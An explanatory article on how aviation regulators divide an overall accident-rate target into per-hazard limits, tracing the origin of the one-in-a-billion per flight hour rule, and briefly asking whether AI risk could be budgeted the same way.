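# How aviation divides an overall safety target into limits for single hazards, and whether an AI risk budget could be divided the same way

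## What a safety target is and how a total is divided

A safety target in aviation is the rate of accidents, or of some dangerous event, that a regulator or planner is prepared to tolerate. Authorities usually divide a total, the overall accident rate they judge tolerable, into shares, one for each hazard, cause, system or organisation. This division is called apportionment, and the total together with its shares is called a risk budget. Aircraft makers design to these shares, and airspace planners use them to decide how close together aircraft may fly.

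### Accident rates and exposure units

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of flying, so interpreting one requires knowing what counted as an accident and whose flights were included. ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization of the United Nations, counted 85 accidents on about 38 million commercial flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. Four of them were fatal, or 0.11 per million departures. IATA, the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in the same year, or 1.32 per million, and eight of them were fatal, according to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026). IATA counted fewer accidents than ICAO but twice as many fatal ones, so the two bodies cannot be counting the same events. ICAO includes only scheduled commercial aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 5,700 kg.

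Engineers write safety targets as powers of ten because the rates are so small. 10^-6 is one in a million, and 10^-7 is one in ten million. ICAO's 0.11 per million departures is therefore 1.1 × 10^-7 per departure. A rate of 10^-7 per flight hour means one event in ten million flight hours on average, which a single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 1,140 years to complete. Large Western-built commercial jets flew 378.5 million hours between 1990 and 2002, according to EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a method paper from the European air traffic management organisation. That is about 29 million hours a year, so an event with a rate of 10^-7 per hour would have happened about three times a year in that fleet.

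The flight hour is an exposure unit, the quantity a rate is measured against. A rate can also be given per flight, per landing or per year, and its value changes with the unit. The same jets made 207.4 million flights, averaging 1.8 hours each, and had 129 fatal accidents. Their fatal accident rate was therefore 6.2 × 10^-7 per flight, or 3.4 × 10^-7 per flight hour.

The choice of unit matters most where the risk is concentrated in one part of the flight. EUROCONTROL counts taxiing accidents per ground movement, collisions in cruise per flight hour and landing accidents per landing. It also separates landings that follow a precision approach, in which a ground-based system gives the pilot electronic guidance down the glide path, from those that follow a non-precision approach, which lacks that guidance. Non-precision approaches made up about 8% of approaches but preceded 17 of the 20 fatal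 landing accidents. The accident rate was 1.6 × 10^-8 per landing after a precision approach and 9.9 × 10^-7 after a non-precision one, about sixty times higher. These rates can't be added directly because they cover different sets of landings. Weighted by how often pilots fly each kind of approach, they combine to just under 10^-7 per flight, which can be added to other per-flight rates.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) measures the risk of failures in aircraft systems as an average probability per flight hour. Its guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as the number of times an event is expected to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft are expected to fly. For failures that matter only in one phase, such as landing, the FAA applies the limit to each flight and does not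 let the maker spread the risk over the hours of cruise. Otherwise the maker of a long-haul type could meet the limit more easily merely because its flights are long.

Two conventions for counting accidents can mislead newcomers. ICAO counts a mid-air collision as two accidents because it involves two aircraft, and a fatal accident counts once however many people die in it. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but ICAO recorded a rise in deaths from 296 to 387. A single accident caused 260 of the deaths in 2025.

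### Two regimes

Aviation authorities use risk budgets in two fairly separate activities, one of which is certifying aircraft designs. Before a new type of airliner can enter service, its maker has to show a regulator, such as the FAA in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, that the design meets airworthiness standards. The standards limit the probability of failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and its occupants produced by one or more failures, whatever their cause. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would cause multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft, and the limit for each catastrophic condition is of the order of 10^-9 per flight hour. The two agencies have harmonised these terms and values. The maker does the analysis, and the regulator assesses it one aircraft type at a time.

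The other activity is airspace planning. ICAO, national authorities and air traffic providers decide how far apart aircraft must stay, so they need to know how often a given spacing would lead to a collision. They use a target level of safety (TLS), the rate of fatal accidents per flight hour that an airspace system is designed not to exceed. For collisions after a loss of vertical separation at cruising heights, ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) records a TLS of 5 × 10^-9 for all causes together. No single company is responsible for meeting that target. Meeting it depends on many operators' altimeters and crews and on the controllers, all of which change from year to year, so ICAO's guidance provides for a new safety assessment at least annually.

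### Dividing from the top, adding from the bottom

Apportionment starts with a total, which can be divided without knowing how risky each component actually is. According to the FAA, British regulators divided an accident rate among categories of cause for Concorde in the 1960s. Several States used a similar method when they studied whether aircraft at cruising heights could fly closer together. They took worldwide accident data, projected it to about 2000 assuming some improvement, and then divided the resulting budget to find the share for vertical collisions.

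In bottom-up estimation, analysts collect failure rates for parts, work out how each failure would affect the aircraft, and combine the results into an estimate for the whole. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, each with a 10^-4 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, and loses hydraulic pressure only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both pumps is 10^-4 × 10^-4, or 10^-8. Now suppose a burst pipe, which has a 10^-9 chance of occurring during the flight, would also cause a loss of pressure. The analyst adds the two probabilities to get an estimate of 1.1 × 10^-8.

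The multiplication in that example assumes that the failures are independent. If contaminated fluid can stop both pumps at once, the true chance of losing both could be as high as 10^-4, ten thousand times the estimate. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and recommends separate studies to look for shared causes. The addition doesn't require independence if the analyst only needs a figure that is not too low.

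Engineers also call fault tree analysis "top-down", but in a different sense. The analyst starts from one failure condition and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. The analyst then calculates the probability of the condition from the probabilities of those failures, rather than dividing a total among them.

ICAO distinguishes risk estimation, which concerns the actual level of risk, from risk evaluation, which concerns the highest level that a safe system could tolerate. A compliance check compares the two, because neither an estimate nor a share of the total is enough on its own to show that an aircraft is safe.

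The total is divided, rather than compared with an estimate for the whole system, largely because nobody designs the whole system. SKYbrary's *Quantitative Safety Levels* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, reports EUROCONTROL's reasoning that a manufacturer with a numerical criterion for its own part can design equipment without analysing everything else. Authorities can also compare actual occurrences with the shares later. These benefits depend on someone making sure that the shares add up to the total.

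### The summation rule

Call the total T. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the actual probabilities, per flight hour, of hazards 1 to n, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be their shares. If every hazard stays within its share, and the shares sum to no more than T, then

P(at least one hazard occurs) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≤ T.

The first step is Boole's inequality. It holds because an hour in which two hazards occur is counted twice in the sum, although it is only one hour in which something went wrong, so the sum can be too large but never too small. Control engineers use the same chain to split a permitted probability of failure among the constraints that a machine must respect, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) presents it in this form.

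The rule therefore holds even when hazards are correlated. Take four hazards, each with a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7 per hour. If no two ever occur together, the chance of at least one in an hour is exactly 10^-6. If all four always occur together, it is 2.5 × 10^-7. If they are independent, it is below 10^-6 by less than one part in a million. No correlation between the hazards can raise the chance above 10^-6. The expected number of events is 10^-6 per hour in every case, but events that occur together may do far more damage than the same events spread over many years.

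Since the inequality is a theorem, a dispute about a risk budget must be about its inputs. The list may omit a hazard. The probability for a hazard may leave out some of the ways it can arise, such as being set off by another hazard. Or a hazard's real rate may exceed its share even though the calculated rate does not.

The rule holds for any split, equal or not. In the following invented example the total is 10^-6 per flight hour.

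| Hazard | Estimated rate | Equal share | Unequal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^-7 | 2.5 × 10^-7 | 6 × 10^-7 |
| B | 2 × 10^-7 | 2.5 × 10^-7 | 2.5 × 10^-7 |
| C | 8 × 10^-8 | 2.5 × 10^-7 | 1 × 10^-7 |
| D | 2 × 10^-8 | 2.5 × 10^-7 | 5 × 10^-8 |
| Sum | 8 × 10^-7 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |

The estimated rates sum to 8 × 10^-7, so the system is within its total. Under the equal split, hazard A fails because its rate is twice its share, while C and D leave most of theirs unused. Under the unequal split, all four hazards pass with the same rates. A system is certain to meet the total if every hazard stays within its share, but it can also meet the total when one hazard exceeds its share.

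Motion planning for robots and vehicles faces the same problem. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes an equal split as simple "although generally conservative". Its method gives no share to constraints that cannot be violated, which leaves more risk for the others. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats the total as a limited resource and distributes it to minimise the plan's cost. This works well when one planner controls all the constraints and bears all the costs. When the shares belong to different organisations, a larger share for one means a stricter limit for another, and who should get the larger share cannot be decided by arithmetic alone.

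### Targets, limits and forecasts

A number like 10^-7 per hour can express an aim, a boundary or a prediction, and aviation documents do not always keep these apart.

A design target is an aim that engineers adopt before they build. A tolerable limit is the level above which an authority considers the risk unacceptable. For example, SKYbrary cites a EUROCONTROL safety rule that the probability of air traffic management directly contributing to an accident of a commercial aircraft must not exceed 1.55 × 10^-8 per flight hour. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, and it can be higher or lower than the target or the limit.

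EUROCONTROL's method paper derives safety targets from an estimate of the actual accident rate and a policy requirement. It fits a downward trend to the accidents of 1990 to 2002 and estimates the underlying rate for 2004 at about 4.2 × 10^-7 fatal accidents per flight. European policy required that the number of accidents caused by air traffic management not rise as traffic grew, and the high traffic forecast was growth of 5.3% a year. The paper therefore reduces its 2004 estimate for each type of accident by 5.3% a year, to 55% of its value by 2015. The results are targets rather than predictions of future accident rates.

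Air traffic management's share of these targets was 2.5 × 10^-8 per flight hour, 1.6 times the tolerable limit. Read strictly, this is absurd, because a system could meet its target and still be intolerable. The analysts called it good agreement, given the uncertainties. That is fair statistically, but it shows how loosely "target" and "tolerable" were defined.

ICAO defines the target level of safety (TLS) as a level of risk "considered acceptable in particular circumstances" and uses it as a ceiling, while EUROCONTROL's paper accepts that it can be a design target. The FAA says its own figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". A limit of 10^-9 per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition therefore does not mean the FAA aims for or expects one such event every billion flight hours.

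Several companies developing advanced AI may each accept a risk that looks small to them, while society bears the combined risk. Could society first set a limit on the total risk, then divide it among developers and hazards, as aviation authorities do?

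## How the limit of one in a billion per flight hour was derived

The limit of 10^-9 per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition comes from a simple calculation based on an accident rate, the fraction of accidents that aircraft systems cause, and an assumed number of catastrophic failure conditions in an airliner. AMJ 25.1309, the European counterpart of the FAA's guidance, gives the clearest account of it. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a group of national regulators whose work EASA later took over, published the AMJ for makers of large aeroplanes.

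### The calculation

The JAA started from historical evidence that serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour. About 10% of these, or 10^-7 per hour, came from failure conditions in the aircraft's systems, such as its flight controls or electrical power. The JAA thought it reasonable that the systems of a new design should cause serious accidents no more often than that.

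This total covered all systems together, so a maker could not tell whether its aircraft met it until it had analysed every system numerically and combined the results. The JAA therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an airliner has about a hundred failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. It divided the total equally among them, which limited each to 10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

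| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of serious accidents | 10^-6 per hour | Accident data, rounded |
| Fraction caused by systems | 10% | Rough estimate from accident data |
| New designs may be no worse | 10^-7 per hour for all system causes | Judgement |
| Number of catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | Convenience |
| Equal division | 10^-9 per hour for each condition | Convenience |

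The 10% is an estimate based on past accidents, but even that involves some judgement, because many accidents have several causes and somebody has to decide which to count. The rule that new designs may be no worse is a policy decision, since accident records can't show how often a regulator should allow systems to cause accidents. The JAA cites no count of failure conditions on any aircraft to support the figure of one hundred.

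An error in any input changes the result by the same factor. With two hundred conditions, each condition's share would be 5 × 10^-10, and if systems caused 20% of accidents, it would be 2 × 10^-9. Regulators state the limit only as an order of magnitude, so an error of a factor of two matters little, but an error of a factor of ten would matter.

### Before Concorde

Airworthiness codes did not always include a numerical limit like this. Tye, who worked at the Air Registration Board (ARB), which then oversaw airworthiness in Britain, described the older approach in *The Arithmetic of Airworthiness*. Designers duplicated or triplicated the parts they had doubts about. The codes either required this duplication or required that no single failure should cause trouble. Tye thought these intuitive assessments had generally been sound, but they involved no accident rate, so there was no overall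 figure to divide among hazards.

Automatic landing made this approach hard to sustain. According to *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021), an article for the International Federation of Airworthiness, the systems that appeared in the early 1960s had so many connections and dependencies that nobody could call them obviously safe. Authorities found the conventional requirements too constraining, so they began to specify a level of safety and left the designer to show, by analysis and test, that the system reached it. The ARB was considering the question by March 1960, the date of a paper on reliability requirements for automatic landing that Howard co-wrote and lists in *Breaking through the 10^6 barrier* (1992).

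At about the same time, Lundberg, the director of Sweden's Aeronautical Research Institute, worked out a general method for dividing a total risk. In *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation* (1962), he objected that under existing practice countless separate risks added up to a total that nobody knew or controlled. He wanted authorities to agree on the total first and then divide it among the separate risks, which he called the "Allotment of Probability Shares".

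Lundberg's method was more elaborate than the one regulators later adopted. He reserved part of the total for risks that nobody had yet conceived of, and a larger part for radically new aircraft, such as supersonic transports, because they were likely to bring more surprises. He divided the rest among foreseeable risks. Some of these were "statistically controllable", meaning that engineers could estimate them, for instance from large samples of laboratory tests, and limit them by changing the design or the interval between inspections. Others, such as collisions, were not, but he gave them shares too. If collisions exceeded their share, the authorities would know to tighten the rules.

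He also did not want the shares to be equal. A risk that was extremely hard to reduce would get a larger share than one that designers could reduce easily, and the shares would also depend on the weight and cost of each reduction. He suggested considering how excusable the public would find each kind of accident, too.

Lundberg proposed a share on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour for one hazard, catastrophic fatigue failure of the structure. He estimated this would mean one such accident every 30 to 40 years across all the world's scheduled passenger flying. He wanted to protect public confidence, because he thought passengers would never forgive an aircraft breaking up in fair weather. He also asked whether the share should be ten times smaller. His figure equals the later limit but comes from a different argument, so the match isn't evidence that British regulators took theirs from him.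 However, the FAA's history of the limit uses the phrase "statistically controllable" in quotation marks, without giving a source.

### The Concorde standard

The division that led to the present limit began with Concorde. *Progress Towards Certification with Concorde* (1971), a lecture to aircraft engineers, traces the aircraft's Anglo-French requirements, the TSS Standards, to a committee on supersonic airworthiness that the ARB formed early in 1960. The ARB was one of two predecessors of the UK Civil Aviation Authority, which dates its own creation to the Civil Aviation Act 1971 (UK Civil Aviation Authority, 2022). The FAA credits the Authority with the work, although it did not exist when the work began.

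According to the FAA, the British regulators followed the first three steps of the same calculation and stopped after limiting the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to 10^-7 per hour. The standard classified hazards as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and gave numerical probabilities for the first three categories but not for individual catastrophic conditions.

Concorde's designers had to follow the fail-safe principle, under which no single failure, however improbable, may foreseeably lead to catastrophe. The standard deliberately omitted a numerical limit for each catastrophic condition, because one could have looked like permission to rely on a single very reliable part. It instead had a verbal rule, quoted in Snyder's NASA paper *Advanced Control Technology and Airworthiness Flying Qualities Requirements*, that no single failure, and no combination of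 failures "not considered Extremely Improbable", should result in a catastrophic effect.

Snyder also quotes the standard as limiting the total for "all airworthiness causes", a wider class than system failures. If that wording also covers structural failures, only part of the total applied to Concorde's systems. The FAA describes it as a total for systems, and the calculation in the JAA's text depends on that reading.

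According to Snyder, the standard was meant to make supersonic aircraft as safe as subsonic ones entering service at the same time. *The Airworthiness Certification of Concorde* (1971) similarly gives the objective as airworthiness at least as good as that of subsonic jets of the time.

At least one hazard on Concorde had its own limit. When a jet engine's rotor bursts, pieces of it can cut through fuel tanks, hydraulic pipes and control runs. *Engine Non-Containment*, a paper by Wallin, the chief propulsion engineer of the British manufacturer's airliner division, reports that the probability of a catastrophe from such debris was not to exceed 10^-8 per aircraft hour. To check this, the engineers needed a model of how the engine would break up, which took three years and many meetings to agree on. They then traced the paths of the pieces through the aircraft and added about a thousand pounds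 of titanium armour.

When the regulator asked about large pieces of compressor disc, the method didn't work because too few discs had burst for anyone to estimate a rate. The regulator instead limited the chance of catastrophe once a disc had burst. That chance depends on the aircraft's layout, not on the engine's reliability. Later British requirements set the limit at 1 in 20 for a fragment of one-third of a disc.

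Wallin does not say whether the 10^-8 for debris counted against the overall 10^-7. If it did, debris alone accounted for a tenth of the total, ten times the 10^-9 it would have received from an equal split among a hundred hazards. American rules now exclude burst rotors from this budget and cover them under separate requirements.

### A hundred equal shares

Wallin's team worked on this one hazard for about six years and produced a certification report two inches thick, supported by about 50 cubic feet of working papers. Checking the Concorde total properly required estimating every catastrophic hazard and adding up the results. The FAA calls this "an onerous and somewhat impractical task", and says the British regulators recognised this while certifying the aircraft.

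Their solution went into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the national code for other aircraft. They assumed that an aircraft's systems have no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and allotted each condition 10^-9 per flight hour. An engineer could then check a condition against its limit without waiting for the rest of the aircraft to be assessed. The fail-safe principle still applied, so a manufacturer could not use the 10^-9 limit to justify a single failure that could lead to catastrophe.

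The FAA's assumption of "no more than" a hundred conditions is slightly stronger than the JAA's assumption of "about" a hundred. If each condition stays within its share, the summation rule guarantees a total within 10^-7 under the FAA's version, but only a total near that under the JAA's. The equal split doesn't require anyone to count the conditions, so an aircraft with three hundred of them could pass every individual check and still reach 3 × 10^-7.

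Unlike Lundberg's scheme, the British one ignored how hard each condition was to reduce and what a reduction was worth. A condition that designers could make a thousand times less likely at little cost got the same share as one that they could barely bring down to 10^-9. The scheme also set nothing aside explicitly for conditions that nobody had thought of. Neither regulator describes the unused shares as a reserve, although they could be treated as one, since an aircraft with sixty known conditions leaves forty shares free. The advantage of equal shares was that the British regulators did not have to renegotiate the rule for each new aircraft. Lundberg's unequal shares would have required somebody to judge difficulty and worth system by system.

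In *Systematic Safety*, a British book from 1982, E. Lloyd and W. Tye gave the number a second justification by working upwards from the limit for a single effect. Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, on a mailing list for safety engineers. Lloyd and Tye assumed a hundred possible catastrophic effects, each with a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour, which gives a total of 10^-7 per hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 300,000 hours a year, so one of the hundred effects would occur about once in 33 years. They considered this close to "virtually never" in the life of the fleet.

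This argument depends on the size of the fleet but not on an accident rate. Ladkin puts the number of Boeing 787s in service at 1,115. If each flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would have such an event about every three years. Lundberg had considered making the permitted rate depend on fleet size but rejected the idea. He argued that nobody knows in advance how large a fleet will become, and that it would be unjust to punish a successful type with a stricter limit.

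The origin of the figure of 100 failure conditions is not widely known, even among specialists. Ladkin was replying to Phil Koopman, who had half-remembered an assumption of ten and did not know whether anyone had written it down.

### How the number entered American guidance

US airworthiness standards used the term "extremely improbable" before the FAA gave it a numerical value. Snyder reports that an amendment of April 1970 added multiple failures to the standards for large aeroplanes. An aircraft had to remain capable of continued safe flight and landing after any single failure in its control system, and after any combination of failures not shown to be extremely improbable. When Snyder wrote, European authorities were still applying the TSS Standards to Concorde, and the FAA already placed "probable", "improbable" and "extremely improbable" on a numerical scale of events per flight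 hour.

The figure 10^-9 was also used for automatic landing. For the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Lockheed L-1011, analysts eliminated every hazardous single fault and then had to show that no combination of faults with a probability above 10^-9 per landing was hazardous. This limit differs from the British one because it is counted per landing and applies to each combination of faults. A single failure condition may result from many such combinations.

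In September 1982, the FAA adopted the intent of the British guidance in AC 25.1309-1, its first circular on the subject. The circular used three classes (non-essential, essential and critical) instead of the British four, but its probabilities were mostly the same. AC 25.1309-1A replaced it in June 1988. The FAA and the JAA were harmonising their rules in the 1980s, and the JAA's AMJ 25.1309 matched the new circular in nearly all its definitions and values. The main difference was that the JAA kept "hazardous" as a separate class between major and catastrophic.

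The FAA and the JAA explain the number differently. The FAA's 1988 circular says only that the criteria came from historical data on accidents and hazardous incidents to which failures had contributed. Its background section does not mention the 10% or the hundred conditions, which the JAA gives. American engineers who worked from the FAA circular therefore had the limit without the argument for it, and could easily have assumed that it came entirely from data. The circular remained in force until August 2024, when AC 25.1309-1B replaced it. The new circular adopts the hazardous class and includes the history in an appendix.

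### Two starting points

Vincent starts from a different accident rate. He puts accidents from all causes in the 1970s at roughly four per million flight hours, ten per cent of which is 4 × 10^-7 per hour. He says the authorities set the total for systems lower, at less than 10^-7 per hour, because the objective was supposed to improve safety. He then divides by a hundred, as the JAA does, and gets the same 10^-9.

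Part of the gap may arise because the JAA counts "serious" accidents from operational and airframe-related causes, while Vincent counts accidents from all causes. But Lundberg's figure for scheduled aviation in 1962 was about three per million hours, and his goals were explicitly for fatal accidents. So 10^-6 looks more like a figure rounded down to a safer rate than a record of how safe flying was when the Concorde standard was written.

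The justification for the limit depends on the accident rate the regulators started from. In the JAA's version, the total for systems equals the rate at which systems were already causing serious accidents, so the policy is only that new aircraft must not make things worse. A regulator can defend this by appealing to a level of risk that passengers already accept. If Vincent is right about the rate, keeping it unchanged would have meant a total of 4 × 10^-7 and a share of 4 × 10^-9 for each condition. In that case the regulators asked for a fourfold improvement, and they could not have derived the factor of four from accident statistics. A regulator defending the limit would then also have to explain why it demanded this much improvement and no more.

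For the large Western-built jets of the 1990s, a rate of 10^-7 per hour came to about three accidents a year, so 4 × 10^-7 would have meant nearly twelve. If the rate stays constant, the number of accidents rises as traffic grows. Lundberg therefore wanted the overall goal to become stricter in steps, and thirty years later Howard argued similarly for planned improvements as the world fleet expanded.

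Regulators have not tightened the limit in that way. The fatal accident rate of those same jets, 3.4 × 10^-7 per flight hour, was about a third of the JAA's starting figure. The same calculation, with the same 10% and hundred conditions, would give 3.4 × 10^-10 for each condition. The FAA explains in the 2024 circular that it kept the Concorde-era values because aircraft systems remain acceptably safe in service. It attributes that safety to fail-safe design and to qualitative and numerical guidance used together, so the service record is not enough to determine how much of the safety is due to the 10^-9 limit in particular.

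Vincent reported in 2021 that EASA planned to apply the 10^-9 limit to catastrophic failures of electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas. However, the limit was derived by assuming that a large airliner has a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions.

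## What the limit requires of an aircraft design

The limit of 10^-9 applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft maker first has to work out which conditions are possible and how serious each would be. In this step, called a functional hazard assessment, engineers list everything the aircraft and its systems do, such as braking or showing the pilots their altitude, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. The FAA expects makers to start the assessment early and update it as the design develops. Engineers also have to consider functions together, because several conditions that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic in combination.

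### Severity classes

The assessment places each condition in one of five classes, and the class determines how often the condition may occur.

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Allowed probability | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None that matters for safety | Inconvenience | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or function | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10^-3, for reference only |
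| Major | Significant loss of margin or function | Significantly more work for the crew, distress and possibly injuries in the cabin | Remote | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin or function | Pilots too overloaded to be reliable, or serious or fatal injuries to a few other people | Extremely remote | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 |

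The FAA defines the probability terms in words as well as numbers. It expects a probable condition to occur at least once in the life of each aircraft. A remote condition may occur several times across a number of aircraft, and an extremely remote one may occur a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type. The FAA does not expect an extremely improbable condition to occur on any of them. Suppose a type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A condition at the 10^-7 limit would occur about six times, which fits the definition of extremely remote. A condition at 10^-9 would have about a 6% chance of occurring.

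Each limit is a hundred times stricter than the one before it, so the choice of class can matter more than the calculation that follows. The line between hazardous and catastrophic is also less sharp than the table suggests. A catastrophic condition kills two or more people, while a hazardous one may kill "a relatively small number". The FAA proposed a note defining a small number as one, which manufacturers called too restrictive. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that revised these requirements, the FAA rejected the Canadian request and dropped its own note. Manufacturers have drawn the line in different places depending on the size of the aircraft and the fleet, and the FAA still accepts this.

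Some hazards fall outside the scheme. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a probability, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. The scheme requires makers to consider external events such as bird strikes and lightning, but not sabotage or other intentional acts.

### Average probability per flight hour

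To compare a condition with its limit, the maker estimates its probability on each flight in an aircraft's life. If there are n flights with an average length of t hours, and the probabilities are P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₙ, then

average probability per flight hour = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) ÷ (n × t).

The probabilities can differ between flights because an undetected failure becomes more likely as time passes since the last check.

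Dividing by time puts long-haul and short-haul aircraft on one scale, but the result depends on whether the risk grows with the length of the flight. *Normalized Average Probability*, an article on the mathematics website MathPages, compares two faults. One can occur at any moment, at a rate of 10^-9 per hour, and the other only in the first half hour, with a probability of 10^-8 per flight.

| Fault | Score on 10-hour flights | Score on 2-hour flights |
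|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 in every hour | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |
| 10^-8 on every flight | 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-9 |

The second fault scores five times higher on the short-haul aircraft, which takes off five times as often in the same number of hours. MathPages argues that this is the right answer because the aim is to limit deaths per passenger-mile, and hours are a fair substitute for miles because large airliners all cruise at roughly the same speed.

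The FAA, however, applies the limit to each flight when a condition matters only in one phase of flight. The maker divides the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length, so the second fault has an official probability of 10^-8 per hour on both aircraft and exceeds the limit on both. On ten-hour flights, a take-off fault that just meets the limit contributes only 10^-10 per hour actually flown, so adding up the official figures would overstate the aircraft's risk.

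The limit is "on the order of" 10^-9. The FAA interprets that phrase to allow a calculated probability of up to three times the stated value for catastrophic and hazardous conditions, and up to twice for major ones. A result of 3 × 10^-9 is therefore acceptable, but 5 × 10^-9 is not unless the FAA accepts a larger factor in that case. The agency allows this margin because data on component failures are seldom precise enough to justify an exact cutoff.

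Other inputs can be far less certain. A manufacturer may multiply a failure's probability by the probability of the conditions in which the failure matters, and the FAA publishes accepted values for many of these conditions. For the probability that pilots need a stall warning, it lists 10^-2 per flight from in-service observation and 4 × 10^-6 from a 2017 Dutch study. These values differ by a factor of 2,500, so a warning system that is well within its limit using the lower value could be well outside it using the higher one.

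The FAA treats the calculation as supporting evidence. A result below 10^-9 is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. For very simple and conventional equipment, engineers may not need a calculation and can rely on judgement, the design's redundancy and the record of similar systems.

### Dividing a share inside one system

A catastrophic condition can usually arise in several ways, and the 10^-9 limit applies to their combined probability. Manufacturers can divide this limit among the causes using a fault tree. Analysts add the probabilities of alternative causes and multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must happen together, as in the earlier example of the hydraulic pumps.

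In an invented example, either of two channels can perform a vital flight-control function. The aircraft loses the function if both channels fail or if both of their electrical supplies fail. The maker might give each of these two combinations of failures half of the failure condition's share, which is 5 × 10^-10 per flight hour.

The first branch then determines how reliable each channel must be. Suppose a channel fails at a rate of r per hour, and a test confirms that both channels work before every five-hour flight. Each channel has a chance of about 5r of failing during the flight, so the chance that both fail is about 25r². Dividing by five hours gives 5r² per flight hour, which equals 5 × 10^-10 when r is 10^-5. The supplier must therefore build channels that each fail no more than once in 100,000 hours on average.

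This result depends heavily on the test before each flight and on the independence of the channels.

| Assumption | Probability per flight | Result per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent channels, both checked before every flight | 5 × 10^-5 × 5 × 10^-5 = 2.5 × 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-10 |
| Failure of one channel stays latent for up to 1,000 hours | 5 × 10^-3 × 5 × 10^-5 = 2.5 × 10^-7 | 5 × 10^-8 |
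| 1% of channel failures disable both channels | 10^-7 × 5 = 5 × 10^-7 from these alone | 10^-7 |

In the second row, one of the channels can fail without anyone knowing until mechanics inspect it, which they do every 1,000 hours. Just before an inspection, the chance that it has already failed is 10^-5 × 1,000, or 1 in 100. Just after an inspection, the chance is close to zero, so the average is about 1 in 200. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* derives this factor of one half from the FAA's formula. The parts are as reliable as before, but the condition is a hundred times more likely and far over its limit. To bring this branch down to 10^-9, mechanics would have to inspect the channel every three flights, or at least every eleven with the tolerance of three.

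The third row is worse still. If one channel failure in a hundred comes from something that disables both channels, such as contaminated fluid or a shared manufacturing defect, both fail together at 1% of 10^-5, or 10^-7 per hour. That is 200 times the rate at which both fail independently. Making each channel ten times more reliable would cut the rate of independent double failures a hundredfold but the rate of shared failures only tenfold. Even if shared failures took up the condition's whole limit of 10^-9 per hour, they could make up no more than 1 in 10,000 channel failures.

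A real fault tree can contain dozens of combinations that could each cause the condition on their own. According to MathPages, the exact formula for the chance that at least one of 30 such combinations occurs has over a billion terms. Analysts often add the 30 probabilities instead, which applies the summation rule within a single condition.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

American and European rules both keep the fail-safe principle of the Concorde standard as a requirement separate from the 10^-9 limit, so it applies whatever failure rate the maker calculates. If losing one bolt in a control system would bring down the aircraft, the designer has to provide something that contains the failure, such as a second path for the load, even if the maker can show that such bolts fail only once in 10^12 hours.

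The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent of each other. An event that disables both channels in the example therefore counts as one failure, and the design would break the rule even if that event were rare enough to fit within the 10^-9 limit. This definition rules out an easy misuse of fault trees, in which a designer adds a second channel and multiplies the two failure probabilities even though the failures are not independent.

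A narrow exception covers failures so implausible that "any knowledgeable, experienced person" would conclude they would not occur. The FAA does not let makers use probabilities to reach that conclusion. Makers also generally may not excuse a single failure because it is catastrophic only in certain weather, unless that weather is extremely remote or outside the aircraft's normal flight envelope.

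The FAA acknowledges that it inadvertently removed the general version of the rule in 1970, although it kept an explicit version for flight controls. Manufacturers kept following the rule as industry practice, and the FAA restored it to the general requirement in 2024.

European guidance also limits the use of probability calculations for some pairs of failures. *CS-25 Amendment 24*, EASA's 2020 revision of the European standard for large aeroplanes, covers designs that rely on the control system's stiffness or damping to prevent flutter, a dangerous vibration of the wings or tail. For these designs, EASA does not normally accept that the failure of two hydraulic systems or two electrical systems is extremely improbable, "regardless of probability calculations". The aircraft has to remain free of flutter after such a double failure.

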